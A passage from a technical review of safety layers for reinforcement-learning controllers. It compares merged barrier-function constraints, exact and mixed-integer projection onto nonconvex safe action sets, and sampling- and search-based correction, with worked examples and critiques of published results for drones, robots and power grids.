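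In their experiment an agent moves across a plane to a target while avoiding three obstacles. No barrier function fell below zero in 1,000 training episodes, and all 200 test runs were safe. The formula was also fast:

| Average time per training step (seconds) | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 30 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged closed form | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Batched QP solver | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
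| CVXPYLayer, a general optimization layer | 0.84 | 1.45 | 2.26 |

The merged formula was 7 to 10 times as fast as the batched solver. The comparison did not include enumeration, which would have been a stronger baseline. For a two-dimensional action, enumeration has only 7 possible active sets to check with 3 constraints, and 466 with 30.

The gap can rule out a lot of safe space. Wang and colleagues set κ = 2 and define each barrier function as the squared distance to an obstacle minus the squared safe radius. The gap is then at most 0.55 with three obstacles and 1.70 with 30. If the safe radius is 0.5, an agent equally close to three obstacles has to stay at least 0.89 away from each of them. The gap is smaller when one obstacle is much closer than the rest, because the distant ones then have almost no weight.

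A higher κ shrinks the gap but does not solve a second problem, which appears when the slopes oppose each other. Suppose C1 and C2 in the running example come from barrier functions with α = 1, so that h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = −0.1. With κ = 2 the weights are 0.354 and 0.646. The rightward slopes contribute 0.354 and −0.387 and nearly cancel, which leaves the merged constraint

−0.033a₁ + 0.517a₂ ≤ −0.319.

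This constraint hardly limits motion to the right. The closed form returns (1.067, −0.549), which moves the robot away from the slanted wall but breaks C1 by 0.87 and exceeds the motor limit. With κ = 20, the weight of C1 drops to 0.002, and the original proposal satisfies the merged constraint even though it breaks C1 by 0.8. The safety guarantee for the merged function doesn't cover this state, because the robot is already too close to one wall. The joint correction handles this state without difficulty.

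The slopes can also cancel completely. For a robot halfway between two parallel walls 0.6 meters apart, again with α = 1 and κ = 2, each barrier function equals 0.3, but the merged function equals 0.3 − 0.347 = −0.047. No action changes the merged function at that point, so the merged constraint is infeasible, even though the robot could safely stand still. The formula of Wang and colleagues makes no correction where the merged slope is zero, so a proposed speed of 1 toward a wall passes unchanged, whereas the separate constraints would reduce it to 0.3. One centimeter off center, the merged constraint requires a speed of 2.33 back toward the middle.

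Their theorem assumes the merged function is a valid barrier function, but here its safe set is empty. With κ = 20, the merged function is positive at the center, and every speed is still allowed there. This is harmless only if the controller acts again before the robot gets near a wall.

In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) describe how, for a drone among many obstacle points, the merged constraint acts like a single "virtual obstacle" at a weighted average of their positions. If the drone is exactly at that average, the constraint's slopes are zero, and the function is valid only if it satisfies the barrier condition whatever the action. They call checking this during flight impractical and rely on a large κ instead. The guarantee in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*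 (2023) explicitly depends on a similar assumption, that the slopes are nonzero on the boundary of the safe set.

Harms and colleagues also prove that the merged constraint can conflict with a minimum-thrust constraint only in a set of states with zero volume. This is only partly reassuring, because the proof covers the limit of infinite κ and places no bounds on the other control inputs. As the corridor shows, states close to a singular one, which occupy a nonzero volume, can require a larger correction than motors can deliver.

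Their flight tests are stronger evidence. A drone merged the 400 nearest occupied cells of its obstacle map into one constraint, with κ = 20, and flew through a cluttered hallway and a forest. In the forest, an operator tried to crash it. The merged function often fell below zero, which the paper attributes to wind and other disturbances, but the drone violated none of the original constraints. The gap that makes the method cautious probably helped. Computing the merged constraint on a laptop processor took 0.26 milliseconds for 10 obstacles and 3.4 milliseconds for 10,000. Merging is most useful at that scale, where enumeration is infeasible. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) still builds on the same formula.

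Exact correction is the better choice when there are only a few constraints and they push the action in different directions. Mestres and colleagues warn that merging constraints can shrink the safe set and doesn't in general guarantee a feasible QP.

### A worked case: CALOS

CALOS, a safety layer for quadrotors, is small enough for enumeration and has been tested against sequential and approximate correction. It corrects the three torques that turn the drone about its axes, but not the total thrust. Four of its five constraints are tilt limits, which keep the roll and pitch predicted for the next time step between −60° and 60°. The fifth, the decay condition, requires a Lyapunov function V to fall at a rate of at least cV, where c is a positive constant and V is a weighted sum of the squared tilt error and the squared rate of rotation.

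With five constraints and three torques, there are 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 candidate sets. The exact version, CALOS-QP, solves the equations for each set, discards solutions with a negative multiplier or a broken constraint, and returns the remaining torque closest to the proposal. Only 18 of the sets can produce a solution, because the upper and lower limits on the same angle have opposite slopes and cannot bind together. The sets don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can test them in parallel for thousands of simulated drones. CALOS-P, an approximate version, repeatedly corrects for all broken constraints together, with damping to keep the steps stable.

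Cesareo and colleagues trained a policy with each version in 4,096 parallel simulations. They compared the results with a policy trained without a layer and with three simpler layers. The first enforces only the tilt limits, using damped corrections. The second shrinks the proposed torque to make V fall. The third, a "cascade", corrects the tilt, then shrinks the torque, then checks the tilt. The tests used the looping path from training, a larger loop with 43% higher peak speed, and a circle. The drone started far from its path in the tests on the larger loop and the circle, neither of which was used in training, and in the training-path test that produced the roll figures.

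| Layer | Mean error, training path (m) | Mean error, faster loop (m) | Mean error, circle (m) | Largest roll | Episodes over 60° | Longest violation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.165 | 116.9° | 4,096 | 6 |
| Tilt limits only | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.040 | 68.7° | 1,122 | 3 |
| Shrinking only | 0.127 | 0.256 | 0.569 | 180.0° | 2,988 | 27 |
| Cascade | 0.108 | 0.243 | 0.352 | 175.4° | 1,599 | 14 |
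| CALOS-P | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 71.5° | 4,096 | 3 |
| CALOS-QP | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.042 | 99.9° | 3,069 | 9 |

The table supports the case against sequential correction. When the drone is far off course, V is large and the shrinking step reduces the torque to almost nothing, although the drone needs torque to recover. A joint correction can instead change the torque's direction and keep most of its strength.

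The evidence that the exact joint correction improves safety is much weaker. The layer with only the tilt limits had a smaller maximum roll, fewer episodes with violations and shorter violations than CALOS-QP. It also tracked the path slightly better in both unseen tests. However, CALOS-QP had no roll violations on the training path when the drone started on it. The paper's conclusion that violations lasted at most three consecutive steps under large disturbances is true of CALOS-P, but CALOS-QP's violations lasted up to nine. The text also gives errors below 0.08 meters for both versions on the unseen paths, but the table lists 0.113 meters for CALOS-QP on the faster loop.

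The tracking gains come mainly from training, not from the correction itself. With the layer switched off at test time, the errors on the training path were 0.062 meters for the CALOS-P policy and 0.067 meters for the CALOS-QP policy, almost the same as with it on.

Cesareo and colleagues stress that CALOS-QP always found a feasible solution in their tests. This follows almost automatically from how they set up the problem. The QP doesn't limit torque, and a torque that changes the drone's spin about the vertical axis doesn't affect its tilt. The solver can therefore meet the tilt limits first and use the spin to make V fall as fast as the fifth constraint requires. This works whenever the drone has some spin about the vertical and isn't tilted by exactly 90°, because the slopes of the constraints that can bind together are then linearly independent. The torque required may grow without bound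 as that spin gets smaller. If the drone has a tilt error but isn't rotating at all, the slopes of the fifth constraint are zero and no torque satisfies it, but a simulation will almost never reach exactly such a state.

Feasibility in this sense doesn't show that the motors could deliver the corrected torque. This may explain how the drone reached a roll of 99.9° even though the solver found a torque that kept the predicted roll within 60° at every step. The tilt constraints limit only the tilt predicted for the next step, so they may start to bind when the drone is already turning too fast. For example, stopping a rotation of 5 radians per second within a step of 0.01 seconds would take an angular acceleration of 500 radians per second squared. Errors in the linear prediction could also have contributed. The paper doesn't report the torques, so readers can't use its data to distinguish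 the two explanations.

The caption gives 200 episodes, but the violation counts go up to 4,096, the number of parallel simulations used in training. If each simulation contributed one episode, CALOS-QP exceeded the roll limit in 75% of episodes and the tilt-only layer did in 27%. The paper doesn't confirm this, so the counts can be used to rank the layers only if every layer ran the same number of episodes.

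A more informative test would add an upper and a lower limit for each torque to the QP, as Pham and colleagues did for their robot arm. That would make 11 constraints and 232 candidate sets, still few enough to enumerate. The solver would then report a conflict whenever the motors are too weak to meet the tilt limits and the decay condition at the same time.

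## Exact correction on nonconvex safe sets

The joint correction relies on linear constraints, which produce a convex safe action set. A robot that can pass a pillar on either side has safe actions in two separate regions, with unsafe actions between them. A nearest safe action still exists, but finding it requires searching both regions, and a small change in the proposed action can move it from one region to the other.

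### What convexity provides

On a convex set the nearest safe action is unique. If two different safe actions were equally near to the proposal, their midpoint would also be safe and would be nearer than either. The projection is also continuous, because the corrected action never moves further than the proposal does:

‖proj(p) − proj(q)‖ ≤ ‖p − q‖.

Something similar usually holds when the state changes. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the solution of a CBF layer's QP is locally Lipschitz in the state under suitable regularity conditions. Near any state, the corrected action therefore changes at most in proportion to the change in state, so the equations of motion for the robot and its layer have a well-defined solution.

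Bunt and Motzkin proved the converse in the 1930s. In a finite-dimensional space with ordinary straight-line distance, a closed set (one that includes its boundary) gives every point a unique nearest point only if the set is convex. So for every closed nonconvex safe set, at least one proposed action has two or more nearest safe actions. The projection jumps at such a tie, because moving the proposal slightly toward one of the tied actions makes that action the only nearest one.

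### Two safe regions with a gap

Suppose the robot from the running example is now in the open, with a pillar close on its right, and the policy wants to drive right. The constraints C1 to C3 no longer apply, but the motor limits do. To clear the pillar, the robot has to move forward or backward at a speed of at least 0.5:

a₂ ≥ 0.5 or a₂ ≤ −0.5.

The layer can leave a₁ unchanged. If the policy proposes a₂ = 0.01, the nearest safe value is 0.5, and if it proposes −0.01, the nearest is −0.5. A change of 0.02 in the proposal changes the corrected action by 1.

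Any other correction rule that leaves safe proposals unchanged would also be discontinuous. Such a rule maps −0.5 and 0.5 to themselves, so if its output varied continuously between those two proposals, it would pass through 0, which is unsafe.

Near the tie, sensor noise can flip the choice at every time step, so the robot shakes back and forth beside the pillar without getting past it. A simple remedy is to keep the side chosen at the previous step unless the other side is nearer by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a robot passing on the forward side switches only when the proposal falls below −0.05. The correction is then at most 0.1 longer than necessary. The jumps also affect learning, which a later section covers.

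Choosing a side too early can cause a worse error. Suppose a wall ahead also limits the forward speed to a₂ ≤ 0.4. For the proposal 0.01, a layer that keeps only the nearer side must satisfy both a₂ ≥ 0.5 and a₂ ≤ 0.4, so it reports that no solution exists. That is correct for the chosen side, but the robot could still safely use a₂ = −0.5.

A layer can make this choice without anyone noticing. If it replaces a round obstacle with one straight line on the side nearest the proposal, it discards every action beyond that line. It should check those actions before relaxing a constraint or switching to a fallback action.

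### Encoding the choice

A mixed-integer program can keep both sides in one problem. It adds a binary variable z, which is either 0 or 1, and a constant M large enough to switch a constraint off:

a₂ ≥ 0.5 − Mz

a₂ ≤ −0.5 + M(1 − z).

With M = 1.5 and z = 0, the constraints become a₂ ≥ 0.5 and a₂ ≤ 1, which is the forward region. With z = 1, they become a₂ ≥ −1 and a₂ ≤ −0.5, which is the backward region. The motor limits already keep a₂ between −1 and 1, so M = 1.5 is the smallest value that excludes no safe actions. With M = 1.2, setting z = 1 would require a₂ ≥ −0.7 and exclude the safe actions from −1 up to −0.7.

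Solvers handle the binary variable by branch and bound. They first let z take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary QP called a relaxation. With z = 0.5, the constraints allow any a₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, so the relaxation returns the proposal 0.01 unchanged, with an objective value of zero. Because z isn't a whole number, the solver splits the problem into two branches. Fixing z = 0 gives a₂ = 0.5 with an objective value of ½ × 0.49² = 0.120, and fixing z = 1 gives a₂ = −0.5 with a value of 0.130, so the solver returns 0.5. Adding the wall's limit of 0.4 leaves the first branch with no solution, and the solver returns −0.5.

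With only two branches, the solver is simply trying both sides, but the bounds become useful when there are more obstacles. Relaxing the problem cannot raise the minimum objective value, so the relaxed minimum of a branch is a lower bound for every complete choice within it. Suppose the robot must also avoid five obstacles with four faces each, and the solver has already found an action that is safe from everything, with an objective value of 0.125. The branch with z = 1 has a lower bound of 0.130, so the solver can discard all 1,024 combinations of faces for the other obstacles in that branch at once.

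This isn't guaranteed to happen often enough. Ten obstacles with four faces each give 1,048,576 combinations, and in the worst case the number of branches grows about as fast as the number of combinations. A solver that runs out of time can still return the best complete solution it has found. That action satisfies all the constraints but may not be the nearest one that does. If the solver hasn't found a complete solution, the layer has no action to return, and the search hasn't established whether a safe one exists.

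In practice the search can be fast. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot on a narrow path among 13 irregular polygons. Each polygon has at least three faces, so there are at least 3^13 (about 1.6 million) combinations of faces. Their layer uses one binary variable per face and tightens each constraint to keep the robot's chance of leaving the safe set during a 150-step run below a chosen level, 10% in this simulation. Over 4,500 corrections, the commercial solver Gurobi took an average of 7.3 milliseconds per correction and at most 44.6.

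They compared this with a shortcut that picks one face per obstacle and solves the remaining QP. It first picks the face of each obstacle that the robot is furthest beyond and, if that fails, tries other faces of the most threatening obstacle. Any action it finds meets the same constraints as the exact method's action. The shortcut took 5.4 milliseconds on average and 17.3 at most, though part of the difference may be because it used another QP solver.

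In 90% of the cases that needed a real correction, the shortcut found practically the same action as the exact method. In the worst case, its correction was about four times as long, or almost 18 times as large in squared distance. The shortcut's main benefit is therefore its shorter worst-case time, which is what matters for a controller with a deadline. But Teuwen and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of attempts, and a layer that stops after a few can again report a conflict that doesn't exist.

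If the safe set consists of a few convex pieces, a layer can skip branch and bound, project onto each piece and keep the nearest result. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (2022) describes how to compute such pieces in advance. The method starts from the states that meet the constraints and repeatedly keeps the pairs of state and action whose next state stays in the set whatever the disturbance. For systems made up of linear parts, the result is a union of polyhedra (shapes with flat faces). But the number of polyhedra can grow with each repetition, and each one adds a projection at run time.

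### Constraints from reachable sets

In the pillar example, the safe speeds are already known. For a car or a drone, later positions depend nonlinearly on the action, and a disturbance can push the system off its predicted course. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, derive the constraints from reachable sets that depend explicitly on the action.

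They write each action as the center of the allowed range plus scaled factors α, each between −1 and 1. For a steering angle between −0.3 and 0.3 radians, α = 0.5 means 0.15 radians. They then compute where the system could be after a given time under every allowed action, without fixing α. This gives each reachable state as a polynomial in α, plus a term for disturbances and approximation errors. Substituting a specific α gives the states that action could lead to.

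Each obstacle is a polytope, a shape bounded by flat faces, and a position is outside it if it lies beyond at least one face. Substituting the polynomial into the inequality for a face, with the uncertain term at its worst value, gives a constraint on α. The actions that avoid the obstacle are those that satisfy at least one of these constraints, so they form a union, one set per face. The method repeats this for each time interval in which the reachable set touches an obstacle, and the safe actions have to lie in all of the resulting unions. The correction problem is then

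minimize ‖α − αₚ‖² subject to at least one face constraint for every obstacle and time interval,

where αₚ stands for the proposal. One binary variable per face turns it into a mixed-integer program. Distance here is measured in α, so a change of one tenth of the steering range costs as much as a change of one tenth of the speed range. This is often sensible, but it can pick a different action from the projection in physical units.

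Their worked example has two factors, a proposal of (0.3, 0) and an obstacle with two faces. The nearer alternative requires

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3.

The paper gives (0.04, 0.2) as the optimal solution. At that point the left-hand side is −0.244, so the solution violates the printed constraint by about 0.06. Solving the problem numerically gives an optimum near (0.012, 0.19), slightly further from the proposed action. The error doesn't affect the method. The example's equations of motion can be solved by hand, and the solution shows that the printed action still avoids the obstacle, because the constraint allows for more uncertainty than the stated disturbance can cause.

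Polynomial constraints with binary variables are slow to solve. To speed this up, Kochdumper and colleagues enclose each reachable set in a slightly larger one that is linear in α and minimize the sum of absolute changes instead of squared changes, which gives a mixed-integer linear program. Because the sets are enlarged, this version accepts no unsafe action but can miss safe ones. They therefore suggest testing the proposed action against the original constraints first and using the linear version only if the action fails that test.

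The basic method holds one action constant over the planning horizon. If the action may change once halfway through, the system can reach more states, so a safe plan is more likely to exist.

They tested the layer on four systems:

| Test | Problem solved | Average solve time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model racecar | Mixed-integer quadratic program | 0.14 s | Reached the goal; crashed into an obstacle without the layer |
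| Car in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios | Simplified mixed-integer program | 0.043 s | Collisions fell from 10 to 0; goals reached rose from 1,907 to 1,925 |
| Simulated quadrotor in two dimensions | Nonlinear program without binary variables | 0.004 s | Stayed in the safe region; broke the constraints without the layer |
| Simulated quadrotor in 100 tunnels | Simplified mixed-integer program | Not reported | Average correction of 1.13 m/s, compared with 1.22 m/s for an earlier method |

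The racecar is the best evidence that the method can run on a real machine. An average solve took 0.14 seconds on the car's onboard 1.9 GHz processor, and in that time the car travels 7 centimeters at its maximum speed of 0.5 m/s. The same delay would be serious on a faster car, but the method can account for it by starting its prediction from the states the car could be in when the computation ends. If the solver takes longer than planned, the car keeps following its previous safe plan.

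The traffic test covers the most situations. The guarantee rules out collisions as long as the predictions about the other cars hold, so the number of goals reached is more interesting than the absence of collisions. Only ten runs without the layer ended in a collision, so at least eight of the 18 additional successes came from runs that had failed in some other way. Merging nearly identical constraints from neighboring time intervals cut the average solve time to 0.035 seconds, but one fewer run reached its goal.

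The two-dimensional quadrotor test provides little evidence about nonconvex correction because its safe set was convex, which is also why the solver was so fast. In the tunnels, the layer corrected the policy in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps. The earlier method, which picks safe actions by random sampling, made corrections that were only about 8% larger. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that smaller corrections make the drone more likely to complete its task, but they don't report how many tunnels it completed with either layer.

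### Switches, batteries and schedules

In power systems, nonconvexity often comes from equipment with discrete modes. A battery either charges or discharges, and a machine is either on or off. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) argues that differentiable projection layers don't suit electric vehicle dispatch because they handle only convex problems and the dispatch modes are discrete. It instead puts a time-limited mixed-integer linear program in the decision loop.

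Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler layer on hardware in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*. They built four copies of a house's electrical circuit, each with solar panels, a battery and an emulated car charger, and planned 48 days of tests in which four controllers took turns running each house. Every five seconds, the layer corrects the battery and charger settings so that the power drawn from or sent to the grid stays within its limit. One binary variable prevents the model from charging and discharging the battery at the same time, so the solver has only two cases to compare.

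The system was not safe, even though the problem was small. Under the reinforcement learning controller, the houses exceeded the grid limit by 593.9 watt-hours in total, compared with 27.1 under a controller based on decision trees. The paper calls the layer error-prone and says training is safe only if the model of the constraints is accurate. The layer also acts only every five seconds, so it can't react to a load that rises in between.

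As printed, the paper's cost function adds the battery correction to the charger correction and then squares the sum, so raising one setting and lowering the other by the same amount gives a cost of zero. The nearest action then isn't unique, even when the limits are convex. Squaring the two corrections separately avoids this and may be the intended formula.

*Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) describes a related problem in small direct-current grids. A command can be feasible when dispatched and still drive the grid out of its safe region during execution, because the dispatch model leaves out the grid's fast dynamics. Solving the mixed-integer program more accurately doesn't prevent this.

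Some layers avoid the joint problem by making the discrete choice first. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) assigns tasks with the Hungarian algorithm, a fast exact method for matching problems, and then corrects the robots' paths with a QP. For an industrial site, *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) removes forbidden options from the policy's discrete choices and then moves the power settings into their allowed intervals.

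Both take much less computation than a joint search, but as with choosing the nearer side of the pillar, the first choice may leave no safe option for the second. The 2025 paper rules this out by assuming continuous constraints designed to always leave a safe option. Without that property, the layer needs a way to go back and change the discrete choice. Even when both steps succeed, another discrete choice might have allowed a smaller overall correction.

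### Learned models of the system

If no one has equations for the system, a neural network can learn to predict its next state. Constraints on that prediction are nonconvex in the action, but many networks have a structure that a mixed-integer program can represent without error. Their neurons compute y = max(x, 0), a function called ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) gives the usual encoding for a neuron whose input x lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u:

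y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz.

If z = 1, the first and third constraints force y = x. If z = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0. The bounds serve as M, and a neuron whose input can't change sign needs no binary variable. A network with 50 undecided neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, so tight bounds are worth computing because they can leave fewer neurons undecided.

*Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) instead typically uses a single constant, M = 1,000, in a model that predicts grid voltages. This is simpler but can introduce an error that is easy to miss, because solvers usually accept a binary variable that is within about 0.00001 of a whole number. With M = 1,000, a neuron that should be off can therefore output up to 0.01, and this error passes through the rest of the network.

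*Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei, 2021) uses this kind of encoding in the first method for computing safe actions from a learned dynamics model. In numerical tests, the actions were within 10⁻⁸ of the optimal cost and never violated the safety constraint. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) replaces the exact encoding with a conservative approximation that covers the worst next state the network could predict.

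Newer work applies the same encoding to larger problems. *NEO-Grid* (2025) embeds a learned model of power flow in a mixed-integer quadratic program that keeps voltages close to their target. It controls the grid directly rather than correcting a policy, but a safety layer could use the same constraints. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) passes a box of possible states through the network. A neuron's input may then be positive for some states in the box and negative for others, so each neuron needs several binary variables.

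All of these methods are exact only for the network's predictions. If the network predicts a voltage of 1.04 for an action and the true value is 1.06, the action breaks a limit of 1.05 even though the predicted voltage provably satisfies it. The layer needs a margin for prediction error, which can be largest for actions that were rare in training.

### Keeping only a convex part

The way to handle a nonconvex safe set that takes the least computation is to replace it with a convex subset. Every action in the subset is safe, and the correction is an ordinary projection again. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest using the largest convex subset to speed up their layer, since only nonconvex sets need binary variables. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, note that convex subsets may be needed when the full safe set is too hard to compute.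 *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a convex set from the start, which lets gradients pass through the projection during training.

The subset must lie inside the safe set. The smallest convex set that contains both safe regions of the pillar example is the range from −1 to 1, which includes the unsafe actions in the middle.

Keeping only a₂ ≥ 0.5 removes the jump at zero, but it makes the layer change some safe proposals. If the policy proposes a₂ = −0.8, which is safe, the layer returns 0.5 and sends the robot the other way around the pillar. This correction of 1.3 is larger than any the full safe set would require. If the wall limits the forward speed to 0.4, the subset is empty, and the layer has to switch to the other subset or report a false conflict. If the layer picks a new subset at every step, the jumps return whenever the choice changes.

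A convex subset works well when the right region is clear and stays the same for a while, for example after a planner has decided which side of an obstacle to pass on. If the robot has to make that decision itself and there are a handful of obstacles, Teuwen and colleagues' timings suggest that the exact search is fast enough.

Barrier constraints can have a similar effect over time, as repeated corrections trap a robot at the edge of an obstacle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulates a point moving toward a target among five elliptical obstacles, with all the constraints merged into one smooth barrier function. With the original controller, the safety layer created three stable equilibria away from the target, where the motion stopped, and one unstable equilibrium. Optimizing the controller removed the stable equilibria.

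## Sampling, search and learned correction

Exact correction needs constraints in a form that a solver can handle, such as linear inequalities. Often the designer has only a simulator or a program that checks whether a given action is safe. A safety layer can still correct actions by testing candidates, but it usually won't find the nearest safe action, and if it finds no safe action, one may still exist.

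### Drawing candidates at random

The simplest procedure has five steps:

1. Test the proposed action and return it if it is safe.
2. Otherwise, draw N candidate actions at random from the allowed range.
3. Discard every candidate that fails the test.
4. Return the remaining candidate nearest to the proposal, or the one with the highest estimated reward.
5. If no candidate remains, report a failure and switch to a fallback action.

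The test checks all the constraints at once, so the method needs no changes to handle several constraints or a nonconvex safe set. The candidates are independent, so a graphics processor can test them in parallel.

If a share p of the allowed actions is safe, the chance that N independent draws include no safe action is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 1%, 100 draws include no safe action 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of drawing at least one takes 299 draws.

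The share can shrink quickly as the action gets more components. Suppose the safe values fill half the range of each component, whatever the other components are:

| Action components | Share of safe actions | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 12 | 0.024% | About 12,300 |
| 29 | 0.0000002% | About 1.6 billion |

The share of actions that are safe falls sharply as dimensions are added if many components are each restricted. A single linear constraint through the middle of the range, however, leaves half the actions safe in any number of dimensions.

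Finding a good safe action takes many more draws than finding any safe action. In the running example with C1 and C2, about 17% of the actions within the motor limits are safe, so 16 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. The shortest correction that reaches a safe action has length 0.93. Only 0.18% of the actions within the limits are safe and need a correction at most 0.1 longer than that, so the same chance of finding one of them takes about 1,650 draws.

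A failed search does not prove that no safe action exists. If C3 requires a forward speed of 0.2, the three constraints conflict and every draw misses. If C3 requires only 0.02, the safe set is a triangle that covers about 0.0004% of the range, and 1,000 draws still all miss it 99.6% of the time. Sampling can barely distinguish the two cases, whereas the linear program of the feasibility test separates them immediately. If all N draws miss, the safe set covers less than about 3/N of the range, with 95% confidence.

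### Sampling whole plans

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) keeps the number of dimensions small by sampling plans instead of motor commands. Each plan is a short trajectory described by a few parameters, which the policy chooses. Before the robot runs, RTS computes the reachable set for the whole family of trajectories. During operation, it checks whether the proposed plan's part of that set touches an obstacle. If it does, RTS samples other parameters, discards the unsafe ones and returns the remaining plan nearest to the proposal.

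If no sample is safe, the robot continues its previous plan, which ends in a fail-safe maneuver. A failed search therefore reduces performance but keeps the robot safe, provided that the robot started with a safe plan and the precomputed sets contain its real motion. The tests simulated three robots among static obstacles. One was a drone with 12 state variables, so the method can handle a large state as long as the plan has few parameters.

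Kochdumper and colleagues object that sampling often fails to find a safe action, especially in high-dimensional action spaces, so they use mixed-integer optimization instead. They also point out that RTS computes its reachable sets for a simplified model that generates trajectories, not for the original nonlinear system.

Their tunnel test doesn't show the failure they describe, since the sampled corrections were only about 8% larger than the optimized ones. Those corrections were changes in velocity, which has at most three components, so sampling should do well. The objection is right for a robot with dozens of independently controlled joints, but the comparison didn't include one.

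### Searching for the boundary

When a proposal is unsafe, the nearest safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set, so samples deep inside the set are partly wasted. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) searches for the boundary directly, using only a black-box model, such as a simulator, that returns the next state for a given state and action.

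Their test uses a safety index φ, which is high when an obstacle is near or approaching:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ.

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ is its rate of change, d_min is the smallest allowed distance, and σ, n and k are positive constants. With several obstacles, the index is the largest of their individual values. An action passes if, after the next step, the index is zero or less or has fallen by at least a set amount η.

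The search starts at the unsafe proposal and picks several random directions. Along each one, it takes steps that double in length until it reaches a safe action or leaves the allowed range. If it reaches a safe action, it repeatedly halves the interval between that action and the last unsafe one until the interval is short enough, then keeps the safe end as a boundary point. The layer returns the boundary point nearest the proposal.

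In the running example, a search from the proposal (1, 0.5) in the direction (−0.8, −0.6), with a first step of 0.1, tests points at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. Only the last is safe. Ten halvings then narrow the interval between the last two points from 0.8 to less than 0.001 and locate the boundary at (0.2, −0.1), a correction of 1.0. The search takes 14 tests in total, and its correction is only 7% longer than the shortest one.

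However, only about 9% of directions from this proposal reach the safe set. Moving straight left, for example, breaks C2 before it satisfies C1. The layer therefore has to try about 33 directions for a 95% chance that at least one reaches the safe set. The doubling steps can also jump over a narrow safe region.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second phase for when no direction works. It tests a grid of actions, refines the grid until one is safe, and then searches the line between that action and the proposed one for a boundary point. If the safe set contains a cube (a square in two dimensions) with sides longer than the grid spacing, at least one grid point must be safe. For the tiny triangle in the running example, the largest square that fits has sides of about 0.003, and a grid that fine has about 490,000 points.

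Unlike random sampling, a grid search can prove that the constraints conflict, provided that any nonempty safe set has a known minimum size and the grid is fine enough to hit a set of that size. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of action components. With twenty values per component, two components need 400 points and twelve need about 4 × 10¹⁵. The paper's bound is lower because it counts only the grid points that span the safe set, whereas a search that doesn't know where the safe set is has to cover the full range.

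The paper proves that a robot that starts safe stays safe, and that one that starts outside the safe set returns to it in finite time if the layer includes an extra rule that stops the robot from circling an obstacle forever. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The robot and the obstacles are circles on a plane, and the model predicts the next state exactly.
- Speeds and accelerations are bounded, and some action produces every combination of relative acceleration and turning rate within the bounds.
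- The time step is short enough, and acceleration and turning rate stay constant during it.
- At most one obstacle is critical at any time.

The paper calls these conditions easy to meet. The last one is questionable, because it is close to the assumption behind the 2018 closed-form solution and fails in the same situations, such as corners and crowds. The search can still handle these situations because its test covers all obstacles at once, but the proof no longer guarantees that a safe action exists.

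The time step also matters in practice. In a small simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds, Zhao and colleagues chose actions as if each step lasted 0.00001 seconds, and the index jumped well above zero between steps 50 and 60. With the correct step length, it fell steadily until it was below zero. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the layer had no violations and earned 95% (± 9%) of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods. However, the layer had a perfect model because it could query the simulator that ran the test, while the other methods had to learn safety from experience.

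Searching along random directions becomes less efficient as the number of dimensions grows, though more slowly than searching a grid. For a single linear constraint, a third of directions reach the boundary with a correction at most twice as long as necessary when the action has two components, compared with about 4% for twelve components and 0.2% for 29. The constraint's gradient would give the shortest route to the boundary in any number of dimensions, but a yes-or-no test doesn't provide a gradient.

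### Following the slope of a learned cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a neural network to predict the cost of an action in their Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). They describe USL in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, the paper that accompanies the SafeRL-Kit benchmarks. The network estimates Q_c(s, a), the total future cost after taking action a in state s, with later costs counting less. Each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0. An action passes if the estimate is at most δ, which they set to 0.1.

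If the proposal fails, the layer repeatedly moves the action downhill:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − (η / Zₖ) · (slope of Q_c at aₖ).

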